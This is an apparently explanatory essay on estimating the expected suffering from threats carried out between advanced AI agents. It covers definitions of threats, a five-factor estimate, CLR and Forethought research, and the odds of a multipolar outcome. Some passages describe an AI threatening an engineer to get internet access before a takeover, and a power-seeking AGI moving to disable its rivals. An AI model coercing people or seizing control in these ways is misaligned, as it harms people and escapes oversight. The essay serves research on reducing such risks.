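# Estimating the expected suffering from threats carried out between advanced agents

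## What an executed threat is and how its expected suffering can be factored

Threats between powerful agents could cause suffering on an enormous scale in the long-term future. These agents are mostly advanced AI systems, or states, companies and individuals who act with the help of such systems. If one agent credibly threatens to do something terrible unless another gives way, and the other refuses, the threat may be carried out. *Research priorities for preventing threats*, an essay on a website devoted to such risks, places this among the most plausible routes to a very bad future, but lists as an open question whether serious threats are too unlikely to belong there.

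Nobody has observed a threat carried out between advanced agents, so its frequency can't be counted directly. Researchers have to estimate the expected suffering from its factors: whether several powerful agents coexist, how many threats they make, how many they carry out, what resources they use to do so, and how much suffering results. These estimates depend on what counts as a threat, since a loose definition would include every war and every act of cruelty.

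### What counts as a threat

Here, a threat is a commitment to harm what another agent values unless that agent meets a demand. The threatener makes the commitment, and the target is the agent whose choice the threatener wants to change.

According to the economist Thomas Schelling's classic analysis in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980), someone makes a threat when he announces that he will respond to a certain choice in a way he would clearly rather avoid. A man who threatens to blow up the whole room unless a companion closes the window does not want to die over a draught. His threat will not work unless he has left himself no alternative. He could make it physically impossible to back down, hand the decision to someone with a motive to go through with it, or arrange to suffer so much from backing down that he would prefer even mutual ruin.

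A warning differs from a threat in that the speaker already has a reason to do what he says he will do. A householder who tells a trespasser that he will call the police is giving a warning, because he has good reason to call them anyway. If he says he will shoot, he is probably making a threat. The distinction is less clear when a threatener has bound himself in advance, because he then has a reason to go ahead too. Schelling accepted that such a threatener is in effect giving a warning when he tells the target about his commitment. The test is therefore whether the agent would have had a reason to do the harm before it committed itself. If so, the suffering results from that earlier motive, and an estimate of the damage from threats should leave it out.

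Trade is harder to separate from threats because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coercion, threats and offers share one logical form. In both, one party will bring about some consequence if and only if the other acts in a certain way. "Your money or your life" is robbery in an alley but may be a lifesaving offer from a drug company. Whether a proposal is a threat or an offer depends on the baseline, the situation against which the recipient counts as better or worse off. Kiener's *Coercion* describes the two baselines that philosophers have mostly used since Robert Nozick's 1969 article, a statistical one (what normally happens) and a moral one (what ought to happen). The two give different results in Nozick's example of a slave owner who beats a slave every morning and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer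 by the statistical baseline but a threat by the moral one.

For estimating suffering, a better baseline is the world as it would have been without the threatener. *Convergence and Compromise*, a 2025 Forethought essay on whether groups with different values could bargain their way to a good future, uses this baseline to distinguish trades from threats. Both parties to a trade can agree that it leaves the world no worse, while the target of a threat will probably think the world is worse than if the threatener had never existed, whether or not the target gave in. By this test, Nozick's case is a threat, because without the owner there would be no beating, and we need no moral theory to say so. The drug company is not making a threat, because the patient would be dying anyway. The comparison can be hard to make in practice. If two AI systems have always shared an economy, it isn't obvious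 what the world would be like without one of them, and Baumann, in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, found that telling threats apart from mutually beneficial trades is quite difficult.

Harm with no demand attached is not a threat. *A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) describes agents who might cause vast suffering out of sadism, hatred of an outgroup or a wish for revenge. Such an agent wants the harm itself, so its victim has nothing to concede. But sadism can also serve a threat, as in one of Schelling's examples of a credible commitment, which is to give sadists the power to punish. If the sadist acts only because a demand went unmet, the harm counts as an executed threat.

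Ordinary war also falls outside the definition, but many actual wars include some acts that fall within it. An army that destroys a bridge to halt an advancing column gets what it wants directly from the destruction, whatever the enemy decides afterwards. But a state that destroys a city only because it had sworn to do so if its ultimatum failed has executed a threat. Kiener draws a similar distinction between physical coercion, which acts on the victim's body, and coercion that works through the victim's choice. Baumann thinks it conceivable that the parties to an escalating conflict would threaten worst-case outcomes to force the other side to yield. A rough test for an executed threat is whether the attacker would still have done this particular harm if it had never announced a condition.

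### How a threat ends

A threat can end in three ways: the target yields, the target refuses and the threatener backs down, or the target refuses and the threatener does what it threatened. Only the last is an executed threat.

Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, lays these endings out as a short game. The threatener first decides whether to make a threat, the target then decides whether to give in, and after a refusal the threatener decides whether to go ahead. Clifton also gives a simplified version with illustrative payoffs, in which making the threat already commits the threatener, so that backing down drops out:

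| What happens | Target | Threatener | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Threat, target yields | −5 | 5 | 0 |
| Threat, target refuses, threatener carries it out | −10 | −2 | −12 |

With these payoffs, yielding transfers value from the target to the threatener without destroying any. Carrying out the threat destroys 12 units and leaves the threatener worse off than if it had made no threat. Clifton compares this waste to going to war. Without a prior commitment, a threatener has no reason to lose 2 units by carrying out the threat once the target has refused, and a target that understands this will refuse. An executed threat therefore needs a special explanation, such as a misjudgement or a commitment that the threatener can no longer undo.

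The estimate includes only the third ending, because it is the only one in which the threatener inflicts the harm it threatened. It leaves out other harms from extortion, so a low figure is not evidence that extortion would be harmless. Baumann separates the harm of execution from the resources that targets lose by yielding and from the power that a malicious threatener gains with them. Forethought adds that people with good values may be less willing to make threats themselves, and so could lose most of what they own to extortion even if nobody ever executes a threat. Some of that loss could lead to suffering later, for instance if the money would otherwise have paid for preventing it. But the amount depends on what each side would have done with the resources, which is a separate and uncertain question.

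### Two hard cases

Schelling reprints an old account of the Bhats and Chárans, revered bards of western India, who escorted treasure and guaranteed agreements between chiefs. If a robber approached or a chief broke his word, the bard announced that he would shed his own blood. If that failed, he gashed his limbs with a dagger, and as a last resort he stabbed himself in the heart or beheaded his own child. Fear of the disgrace usually made the offender give in. As with the gashes, a threatener may carry out part of a threat and then win, and the suffering from that part still counts toward the total.

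The bards' work for the chiefs raises the problem of punishment for breaking an agreement, which many people would hesitate to class with extortion. The agreement may have benefited everyone, each party accepted the penalty in advance, and, as Clifton notes, contracts depend on credibility just as threats do. Philosophers disagree over such cases. Kiener reports that on "moralised" views only illegitimate proposals coerce, so an employer who says "do your job or I will fire you" coerces nobody, while on rival views a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" coerces just as a robber does. *Research priorities for preventing threats* treats retaliatory threats and extortion as separate sources of harm and includes the question of how much each contributes.

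A sum of suffering should include the suffering caused by punishments, even legitimate ones. A penalty clause is a conditional commitment to harm, and if someone breaks the agreement and the penalty causes suffering, that suffering is as bad as any other. Most penalties, such as fines, would add almost nothing to the sum. Legitimacy matters a great deal for policy, though, because a ban on all conditional penalties would remove a tool for upholding agreements.

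The bard's child raises a different problem, since the victim is not the person under pressure. Forethought gives a simpler example. Bob cares about animals, Alice does not, and Alice threatens to mistreat many animals unless Bob hands over resources. Bob would not experience the mistreatment himself, but this still fits the definition, because a threatener only has to harm something the target values, and people value the welfare of others. Threats of this kind may matter most for this subject. The more a target cares about suffering anywhere, the more leverage a threatener gets by threatening to cause it, and the victims could be any beings able to suffer, with no part in the dispute and no way to end it by conceding.

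The resources used to carry out a threat and the suffering it causes are separate quantities. Baumann's proposal of a surrogate goal shows this. An agent adopts a harmless extra goal so that threateners target it instead of what the agent otherwise cares about. In his example, the agent comes to care intensely about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. A threatener who makes the sphere has fully executed a threat, possibly using many resources, but nobody has suffered.

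### Suffering risks and expected suffering

The worst outcomes are usually called s-risks, short for suffering risks. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* uses the definition from Althaus and Gloor (2016), events that cause suffering "in cosmically significant amounts". Baumann requires several orders of magnitude more suffering than exists now. That threshold excludes even factory farming, although by the guide's figures people were killing about 70 billion land animals a year for meat by 2020. A civilisation spread over many star systems might cross such an absolute threshold by accident, using a small fraction of its resources. A stricter definition avoids this problem by requiring suffering that is astronomical in scale and also large relative to other expected future suffering.

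In an agential s-risk, an agent causes the suffering deliberately. Baumann contrasts this with incidental s-risks, where suffering is a by-product of some other aim, and natural ones, where no powerful agent is involved, as with the suffering of wild animals. Executed threats are agential even when the threatener wanted only resources, because it chose suffering as the means of getting them. A particular executed threat may be far too small to be an s-risk.

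Expected suffering is the sum, across all possible outcomes, of the amount of suffering in each outcome multiplied by its probability. A 1 percent chance of 1,000 units of suffering contributes 10 units, more than a certainty of 5 units. The calculation needs a common scale on which amounts of suffering can be added. Some moral views in the Center on Long-Term Risk's guide give certain kinds of intense suffering absolute priority over everything else, and someone who holds such a view would want to calculate the sum for those kinds alone.

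### The chain of five factors

Five factors, multiplied together, give the estimate:

Expected suffering from executed threats = P(multipolar outcome) × expected number of serious threats given that × execution rate × average resources spent per executed threat × suffering per unit of resource

A multipolar outcome is a lasting situation in which two or more agents can each seriously harm what another values. The second factor is an expected number, not a probability, because one such future could contain many threats. A threat is serious if carrying it out would cause enough suffering to affect the total. The execution rate is the share of threats that the threatener carries out. The last factor could be zero for some threats, as with the platinum sphere, and it also depends on which beings can suffer, which is controversial for digital minds. The chain excludes threats by a single dominant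 agent against weaker ones and threats during a short-lived struggle for power, so a full total would need extra terms for both.

The multiplication is exact only if each factor is conditional on the ones before it. The number of threats must therefore be the number expected in multipolar futures. Using the average over all futures would discount twice for the chance that no such future arises. The execution rate must be expected executions divided by expected threats, not the average of the rates in different futures. Suppose that two kinds of multipolar future are equally likely, one with 2 threats, of which 1 is executed, and the other with 98 threats, of which none are. The expected number of threats is 50 and the expected number of executions is 0.5, so the correct rate is 1 percent. Averaging the two rates, 50 percent and zero, would give 25 percent, which implies 12.5 expected executions.

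The last two factors allow separate averages only if they are uncorrelated across executed threats. In symbols, with R for the resources spent on an executed threat and W for the suffering per unit of resource,

E[R × W] = E[R] × E[W] + Cov(R, W)

Multiplying average resources per executed threat by average suffering per unit of resources can give the wrong average suffering per threat when the two are correlated. If one threat uses 1 unit of resources at 1 unit of suffering each, and another uses 9 units at 9 each, both averages are 5 and their product is 25, but the true average is (1 + 81) / 2 = 41. If the rates of suffering were swapped, the true average would be only 9. A threatener willing to use many resources might also look for the most painful use of each unit, or it might need many resources because its methods are inefficient. Weighting suffering per unit by resources, which means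 dividing total suffering by total resources, corrects the error. In the first case this gives 82 / 10 = 8.2, and 5 × 8.2 = 41.

This example works through the whole chain with numbers invented only to show the arithmetic. Resources are given as a percentage of everything available to anyone. Suffering is measured in "Earth-years", where one Earth-year is all the suffering on Earth in one present-day year.

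| Factor | Invented value | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| P(multipolar outcome) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Expected serious threats, given that | 5 | 2 threats |
| Execution rate | 2 percent | 0.04 executed threats |
| Average resources per executed threat | 0.5 percent of all resources | 0.02 percent of all resources |
| Suffering per 1 percent of all resources | 1 billion Earth-years | 20 million Earth-years |

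The 20 million Earth-years of suffering from threats in this example is an expected value, and no actual future needs to contain that amount. If at most one threat is ever carried out, and it uses the average amount of resources at the average rate of suffering, there is a 96 percent chance of no suffering from threats and a 4 percent chance of 500 million Earth-years of it.

The second and third values also depend on what the estimator counts as a threat. Suppose she now includes 95 grave penalties for breaking agreements, and nobody ever breaks those agreements. The expected number of threats in a multipolar future rises from 5 to 100, the execution rate falls from 2 percent to 0.1 percent, and the expected number of executions stays at 0.1. If she takes the count of 5 from one source and the rate of 0.1 percent from another that used the wider definition, she gets 0.005 expected executions,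 which is too low by a factor of 20.

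## Published attempts to break the risk into parts

No published estimate appears to give a value to each of the five factors. Researchers have published partial breakdowns: lists of what makes threats work, conditions under which AI systems would fight, and a few rough comparisons with human extinction. They wrote most of these to decide what to research next, which doesn't require numbers.

### Baumann's factors of extortion

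Baumann's *Factors of extortion scenarios* is a long list of what makes a threat more or less attractive. It starts with an example in which Alice and Bob each own $10,000. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money but cost her $500, and she threatens to press it unless Bob sends her $1,000.

Baumann thinks extortion works well only if three conditions hold to a sufficient extent. First, the threatener must stand to gain a lot compared with what she could lose, here $1,000 against $500. Second, the target must have little to gain by holding out compared with what he could lose. Refusing to pay would save Bob $1,000 if Alice backed down, but would leave him $9,000 worse off than paying if she carried out the threat. Third, carrying out the threat must hurt the target much more than the threatener, here 20 times as much.

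Suppose that Alice always presses the button after a refusal and that both care only about their expected money. With these payoffs, the threat is worth making if Bob's chance of giving in is above one third, because a one-third chance of gaining $1,000 balances a two-thirds chance of losing $500. Bob should pay if he thinks the chance that she will press the button is above 10 percent. Estimating how often threats are carried out also requires knowing how likely Bob actually is to give in and how likely Alice is to go ahead, which can't be worked out from the payoffs alone.

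Baumann then gives Bob a button of his own, which would destroy $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of Bob's. If Bob is certain to retaliate, an attack costs Alice $2,500 and Bob $11,000. Alice now needs about a 71 percent chance that Bob will give in for the threat to be worth making. Fewer threateners would accept those odds, but if one did and Bob refused, the two buttons would destroy $13,500 instead of $10,500. A counterthreat can therefore reduce the number of threats while increasing the damage from each one carried out.

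Many of the other factors concern how observers react. A target who gives in invites others to extort her, so meeting a demand for $10,000 may cost her far more than that. A threatener who carries out his threat makes his later threats more credible, but he also shows everyone that he is uncooperative and loses any future trade with the target. Baumann expects the overall effect on reputation to be bad for threateners in most cases, though he calls this far from clear. A threat against something that many powerful agents care about may provoke all of them, so an agent with unusual values is an easier target.

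Commitment is another factor. In one of Baumann's examples, an AI system tells an engineer that it will kill him after it takes over the world unless he connects it to the internet now. It is unclear whether the system could make this threat credible, because it would have no reason to punish him once it had won. Baumann also considers a "threat auction", in which several extortionists threaten the same target and each tries to outbid the others. The target can't satisfy them all, so it is more likely that some will carry out their threats. Baumann tentatively doubts that such auctions would work well, because a target who faces many demands has more reason to refuse every one.

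Baumann doesn't know whether an increase in some factors would help the threatener or the target. Suppose that each agent can read the other's source code. If the target is certain to refuse, the threatener foresees this and makes no threat. But the threatener might first commit to carrying out the threat, and the target would then foresee that and give in. Nobody carries out a threat in either case, but threats are profitable in the second. So even an estimator who knew exactly how well AI systems predict one another wouldn't know whether to raise or lower the expected number of threats.

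### The claim in CLR's research agenda

Clifton makes a much bolder claim about the total in the preface to his research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR). He writes that strategic threats against altruistic values, by powerful AI agents or by people with AI assistance, "may be among the largest sources of expected suffering". His reasons are that threats have endangered civilisation before, most obviously in the Cold War, and that advanced AI may greatly increase the harm they could do.

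The claim that threats are among the largest sources of expected suffering is about rank, so it could be true even if the total is tiny, for example if threats make up a third of it. The ranking also depends on how much suffering to expect from everything else, such as sadism or the by-products of a huge economy. Someone who expects much more suffering from other causes could reject the claim without changing their mind about threats.

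In a later overview of its work on interacting AI systems, the Center on Long-Term Risk lists five possible causes of conflict between intelligent agents. The agents may be uncertain about each other's strength or resolve, unable to commit to an agreement, mistaken about what the other side has just done, or bound by incompatible commitments. They may also not want an agreement, perhaps because they want to do harm. The overview's author thinks these causes make catastrophic conflict between AI systems more likely than many people who work on the long-term future appreciate. He accepts that "some very smart people disagree", and assumes for the rest of the piece that the chance is high enough to matter.

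### The 2022 conditions and fault tree

In 2022, the Center on Long-Term Risk published a sequence of posts about conflict between AGIs, meaning AI systems with general intelligence at or above human level. The opening post, *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, gives two necessary conditions for such work to be useful.

One condition is that AGIs will sometimes fight despite the material losses. This could happen because at least one of them doesn't mind the conflict, or because systems capable enough to start such a conflict aren't capable enough to avoid it. The other condition is that intent alignment, which means getting AI systems to try to do what their overseers want, doesn't make work on conflict redundant. Either alignment isn't enough to prevent conflict, or something can still be done about conflict where alignment has failed.

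Only the condition about fighting bears on expected suffering. Research on conflict would be pointless if alignment alone would prevent every war between AIs, and also if nothing could prevent those wars, but expected suffering would be low in the first case and might be very high in the second. The post openly assumes, without argument, that the expected losses are large enough to be worth thinking about. According to the post, most real disagreement will probably be about quantities, such as the likelihood and scale of different conflicts.

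The next post contains the fault tree, a kind of diagram that engineers use to trace a failure back to everything that could have caused it. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, drew one for costly conflict, which they define as an outcome that every agent involved likes less than some other available outcome. They assume that the agents maximise expected utility, and they build on the work of James Fearon, who in 1995 set out explanations for why rational states go to war. The tree has six causes:

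- **Private information**, which the agents can't or won't reveal.
- **No way to commit** to a peaceful outcome, as when a country attacks a rising rival because the rival can't promise to stay weak.
- **A prize that the agents can't divide**, such as a holy site, with no way to draw lots for it.
- **A bad habit**, in which the agents settle into a pattern that is worse for all of them although a better one is available.
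- **Miscoordination**, for example through incompatible commitments.
- **Fear of punishment for cooperating**, which leads an agent to act in a way that rules out any good outcome.

The first four can cause conflict even when every agent knows how the others will behave and responds as well as it can, while the last two require some uncertainty about the others' strategies. Clifton and colleagues argue informally that the list is complete apart from a few implausible cases, and they consider the bad habit and the fear of punishment unlikely.

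The tree leaves out agents for whom conflict isn't costly, such as one that is purely spiteful or would rather punish forever than accept a settlement it dislikes. According to the paper, such extremes are also unlikely, but milder versions would make the other causes worse, because a somewhat spiteful agent accepts fewer settlements.

Engineers normally assign a probability to each cause at the bottom of a fault tree, then calculate the chance of the failure at the top. Clifton and colleagues give no probabilities. Even if they did, the calculation would have to account for causes that occur together. For example, two countries might hide their strength and also be unable to commit to a deal. If each of these causes has a 10 percent chance of being present, and either is enough to start a war, the chance of war from them is between 10 and 20 percent, depending on how often they coincide.

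The tree also covers much more than executed threats. For example, two AI systems that destroy each other's factories in surprise attacks are in costly conflict, although neither has made a demand. The tree also leaves out threats that succeed, because the target gives in and no conflict follows. Calculating an execution rate from the tree would require knowing how many conflicts began with a refused threat and how many threats never led to conflict.

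The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022) considers the further conditions under which systems that try to do what their overseers want would still end up in conflicts that the overseers wouldn't endorse. The systems would have to be bad at cooperating, or misunderstand what their overseers want from cooperation, and consulting the overseers would also have to fail to prevent the disaster.

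*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* uses the same causes to analyze conflict between AI and humanity. It applies a bargaining model of war and argues that information failures and commitment problems are especially likely between the two, partly because people find it hard to measure what AI systems can do. This difficulty may be smaller between two AI systems that can inspect each other, so a probability of war between AI and humanity couldn't simply be reused for war between AIs.

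### How the breakdowns fit the five factors

The table shows which parts of the chain each breakdown covers.

| Factor | Baumann's list | CLR's agenda | 2022 posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multipolar outcome | Assumed | Open research question | Assumed |
| Number of serious threats | Payoffs, reputation, counterthreats, shared values | Credibility of threats | Not separated from other conflict |
| Execution rate | Commitment, prediction, threat auctions | Credibility and bargaining methods | Causes of costly conflict |
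| Resources spent on execution | Cost to the threatener, as a payoff | No breakdown | No breakdown |
| Suffering per unit of resource | Harm to the target, as a payoff | Surrogate goals, which could lower it | Surrogate goals, which could lower it |

None of these entries includes an estimate. Most of the work is on why threats happen and why they fail, with very little on how much suffering would follow. Baumann's payoffs include harm to the target, but only as a measure of how much the target minds, and his platinum sphere example shows that a target can mind intensely when nobody suffers.

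### Overall probabilities

Few people have published a guess at the overall probability of an s-risk without breaking it into factors, and most of those guesses are comparisons in words rather than numbers.

In a 2017 talk that the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) put on its website, Max Daniel argued that s-risks were not much less likely than human extinction caused by AI. But according to CLR's beginner's guide, the worst s-risks "seem much less likely" than extinction. Both statements may be right, because the guide's claim covers only the worst s-risks and CLR changed its definition of s-risks after the talk.

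The probability of an s-risk can depend heavily on how the term is defined. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* gives an example of an s-risk in which an event creates 10^25 unhappy beings in a future with 10^35 happy ones, or one for every ten billion. By this standard, an s-risk could be about as likely as a civilisation ever filling a galaxy. CLR later adopted a stricter, relative definition, under which the same event might not count.

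Under the later definition, two researchers could agree on how likely threats are and how much suffering they would cause, but still disagree about whether those threats are an s-risk if one expects far more suffering from other sources.

In the invented example in the previous section, there was a 4 percent chance of 500 million Earth-years of suffering from threats. Someone who counts anything above 100 million Earth-years as an s-risk would report a probability of 4 percent, while someone who sets the cut-off at 1 billion would report zero, even though the expected suffering is the same. Even with a fixed cut-off, a probability doesn't determine the expected suffering.

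Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, has informally estimated a probability of about 1 in 30,000, give or take a factor of ten, for an error that makes an AI system pursue the exact opposite of human values. This scenario involves no threat, so the figure can't serve as an estimate for conflict. It also isn't an overall probability of s-risks, since it leaves out every other route to them.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* belongs to a series by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill that concentrates on making good futures better. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, from April 2026, Moorhouse explains that they left out negative futures, but not because they thought them "very unlikely in absolute terms". He gives no probability. A negative future also differs from an s-risk because it only has to contain more bad than good. It could therefore involve much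 less suffering than any s-risk, while a vast and mostly happy future could be positive overall and still contain an s-risk. Forethought's calculation with 1 percent of all resources going to executed threats is an illustration, not a forecast.

To get from an overall probability of s-risks to the expected suffering from executed threats, one would have to know what share of the probability comes from such threats and how bad those cases are on average. Even among threats, researchers haven't settled how much each kind contributes to the expected harm. *Research priorities for preventing threats* lists as open questions how much of this harm comes from threats made by humans rather than AI systems, and how much from threats that target AI rather than humans.

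Forecasts of AI catastrophe in general have a similar weakness. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) points out that they have little empirical evidence behind them, so experts often give their best guesses. He recommends that policymakers also use ways of handling uncertainty that don't rely on probabilities. There are hardly even any guesses to compare for executed threats.

### Is the expected suffering large?

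A rare outcome can contribute most of the expected suffering if it is bad enough, so CLR's case doesn't require executed threats to be likely. Executed threats could be that bad because a threatener chooses the harm for how much the target will hate it, whereas nobody chooses how severe by-product suffering will be. CLR adds that intelligent agents may still end up in conflict, since several of the causes in the fault tree can affect agents who reason perfectly well.

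The usual reply is that a misaligned AI system indifferent to people might kill everyone because they are in its way, but would have no use for their suffering. Keeping people alive in misery would take resources that it could use for its own goals. Conflict is the main exception, because the system can then use suffering as leverage over another agent that cares about it. People who argue this way can accept that conflict is the most plausible route to astronomical suffering and still think it much less likely than extinction.

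The reply argues persuasively that extinction is more likely than an executed threat. A single misaligned system might be enough to cause extinction. An executed threat needs a second powerful agent that cares about the victims, a threat against that agent, a refusal, and a threatener that goes ahead. Even if each of these four had a 50 percent chance given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be only about 6 percent. People with obedient AI systems could also make threats, which complicates the comparison by adding cases in which no system is misaligned.

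Some AI systems might also value harm for its own sake. Clifton and colleagues suggest that training could produce spite if it rewards systems for doing better than their opponents, since harming an opponent is one way to do that. Evolution may have favoured spite in animals for similar reasons. But being willing to accept a small loss to see a rival lose is very different from being willing to create suffering on an astronomical scale. CLR's overview of its research lists the question of how AI systems could come to want that kind of harm as important and open.

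The remaining disagreement is partly about values. If executed threats are 100 times less likely than extinction, they deserve equal weight only if they are 100 times as bad. People concerned mainly with suffering may easily think they are, because extinction itself might involve relatively little suffering, while people who think extinction would destroy an enormous amount of future happiness may disagree. The Center on Long-Term Risk accepts that the case for preventing conflict is clearer for people who focus on avoiding bad outcomes. But nobody has shown whether executed threats are closer to 10 or to 10 million times less likely than extinction. If the figure is 10 million, even many people concerned mainly with suffering might focus on other risks.

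### Why so little is public

Fewer than 50 people worldwide work on s-risks of any kind, according to 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation. Some of them may be keeping their work private. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill write that public work on threats is very limited, partly because learning about the topic can sometimes make threats more likely, so researchers are reluctant to share what they find. They add that they haven't looked into the issue much themselves, despite its importance.

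This makes it hard for outsiders to check the claim that threats are a leading source of expected suffering. They can't tell whether anyone has estimated the missing factors and withheld the result. They also can't count each expression of concern as separate evidence. For existing discussion of threats, Forethought cites only the preface to Clifton's agenda and Baumann's piece on surrogate goals, both published by CLR, so the concern in all three places mostly reflects one group's view.

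Some of the secrecy is justified. A detailed account of how to make a horrifying threat credible would help someone who wanted to make one. Numbers usually reveal less than methods, but they can be risky too, since potential threateners who read that most targets give in would learn that threats work. A threatener would probably learn little from a rough probability that the future will contain several powerful agents, or from a range for how bad suffering is relative to how good happiness is. Researchers could publish those parts of an estimate and show the rest in confidence to a few reviewers who don't already share their conclusions.

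## The chance that several powerful agents coexist

People have published more estimates of the chance of a multipolar outcome than of any other factor in the chain. If they are all read as the chance that several powers remain, the estimates range from 25 percent to about 67 percent, but the forecasters aren't all estimating the same thing.

For an outcome to be multipolar, agents must be able to seriously harm each other, but they don't need equal power. An agent with 2 percent of the world's resources is enough if it can badly damage something that the owner of the other 98 percent cares about, and the larger agent can't take that ability away. (Why such a weak agent would dare to threaten anyone is discussed under the next factor.) Ten AI companies of equal size don't make an outcome multipolar if one government controls them all.

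### Developers, powers and space

Forecasts of "one AI or many" often merge three questions: how many developers are close to the frontier, how many agents hold decisive power after the transition to advanced AI, and whether a division of power lasts once those agents settle space. The answers can differ. For example, ten companies might have similar capabilities until one pulls ahead in the last few months before the transition, or a single company might sell the same system to many governments, each of which then becomes a separate power.

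Decisive power here means what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough to allow complete world domination.

Whether several powers coexist in space matters most for the total expected suffering, because almost all resources are there. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth (Forethought, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, 2025). If two powers merged or one defeated the other before space was settled, they could only ever have used a tiny fraction of all resources to carry out threats against each other.

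A division could also last indefinitely. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes a future in which star systems are much easier to defend than to conquer, so whoever holds them at the start can keep them for as long as they like. Agents could still threaten each other in such a future, because strong defences protect an agent's territory but not everything it values. If an agent cares about suffering wherever it occurs, a rival can threaten to cause suffering in the rival's own territory, where strong defences would keep the agent from stopping it.

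The starting division might be very unequal. A country with a temporary lead could seize most of the solar system and so make its lead permanent. Forethought leaves open whether a country with 60 percent of world output could take much more than 60 percent of the resources in space.

### When a lead turns into control

The main model of how one agent could win comes from a draft paper by two philosophers, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein. They assume that the first power-seeking AGI would want to disable every potential rival as soon as it could, and that the next one would want to defend itself. The result then depends on four durations:

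- takeoff time (TT), from when an AGI comes into existence until it acts on its own and can plan an attack or a defence
- lag time (LT), by which the follower's takeoff starts later than the leader's
- attack time (AT), which the leader needs to plan and carry out an attack that permanently disempowers any undefended rival
- defence time (DT), which the follower needs to put a defence in place.

The leader wins if its attack comes before the follower's defence:

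TT + AT < LT + TT + DT, or LT > AT − DT

One agent wins outright if its lead plus the time its rival needs to prepare a defence is longer than the time it needs to turn the lead into control. Takeoff time cancels out because it is the same for both agents in the model.

Suppose an attack takes 90 days and a defence takes 30, so the critical lead is 60 days. The table compares a lead of 120 days with one of 30, counting days from the end of the leader's takeoff. In the last column, the attack and defence times are uncertain and follow independent normal distributions, with means of 90 and 30 days and standard deviations of 30 and 10 days.

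| Lead | Attack comes | Defence is ready | Result with exact times | Chance of one winner with uncertain times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | Day 90 | Day 150 | One power | 97 percent |
| 30 days | Day 90 | Day 60 | Two powers | 17 percent |

Whether a lead is long enough depends on how long an attack takes. If the leader first had to build factories and robots, so that an attack took 300 days, a 120-day lead would run out 180 days before the leader could strike.

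Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein don't claim to know the durations. In one illustration, they assume that the lead will probably last months while attacks and defences take days, which gives a chance of 92 percent or more that there is a single winner. In another, the lead averages 15 days, an attack takes about 30 days and a defence about 3, and the chance is 0.3 percent.

There is a provisional case that attacking will be quicker than defending, which would let the leader win however small its lead. The evidence comes from cybersecurity. If attacker and defender each have the resources to find only one flaw in the defender's software, they will probably find different ones, and the attacker gets in. A defender with the resources to find nearly all the flaws is much safer, so the advantage may shift to defence as both sides devote more resources to finding flaws. Superintelligent systems would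 presumably devote a great deal to this, which makes the case rather weak.

A leader that could win might still not attack, for instance if failure would bring retaliation or the loss of valuable trade. Winning is also harder with more rivals, since the leader has to defeat all of them. If it had a 90 percent chance of defeating each of five rivals, and the results were independent, it would have a 59 percent chance of defeating all five. An agent that doesn't know whether it is ahead has a further reason to defend first, because a rival may already be preparing to attack.

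The model assumes that a completed defence keeps working, which is convenient but doubtful. If defences can fail later, a follower that survives the first attack may only have postponed its defeat. The model also assumes that an attack's success depends only on timing, so the shape of the takeoff makes no difference. In one of Bostrom's examples, two projects each need a year to get from human-level AI to strong superintelligence, with nine slow months followed by three fast ones, and one project starts six months before the other. The leader finishes three months before its rival reaches the fast stage. If greater capability makes an attack more likely to succeed, a six-month lead would help the leader far more in this kind of takeoff than in one with steady progress.

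### Winning without an attack

A leader might also win by growing faster than everyone else. In Forethought's basic argument, AGI lets a country turn output into more labour, which produces more output, so that larger economies grow faster. With starting output Y₀ and a constant k, output at time t is

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

If two economies start with 60 and 40 percent of world output and follow this equation without trading, the smaller will not quite have tripled by the time the larger has grown a hundredfold. The larger will then have 98 percent of the total.

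The leader needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world, because otherwise the other countries could form a larger trading bloc. The United States has about a quarter. The leader also has to stop others from copying its technology. Forethought considers copying the strongest objection, because companies in the leading country would want to sell their systems abroad, and other countries could take apart any robot or chip they bought. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leader could probably outgrow the world, but only with a large, coordinated effort to prevent copying. A bloc of allies that excludes its opponents seems most likely to make that effort.

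A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* replies that leaks and spying happen at human speed, so stolen ideas won't spread a hundred times faster even if the leader's technology advances a hundred times faster than normal. But this applies less to followers with good AI systems, which could do much of the copying.

### How close developers are today

Most recent measurements compare closed models, which only their developers can run directly, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measures the gap with a capabilities index that combines many benchmarks. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, up from three months when Epoch last measured the gap in October 2025.

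The gap between open-weight and closed models seems to be shrinking in cyber capabilities. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that recent open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

These figures may understate how far the followers are behind. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, compares public benchmarks with private ones and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. A short lag in months can also mean a larger gap in capability. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the open model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model only 3.4 months older, but it scored 51 on the index used there, while the best closed model scored 60.

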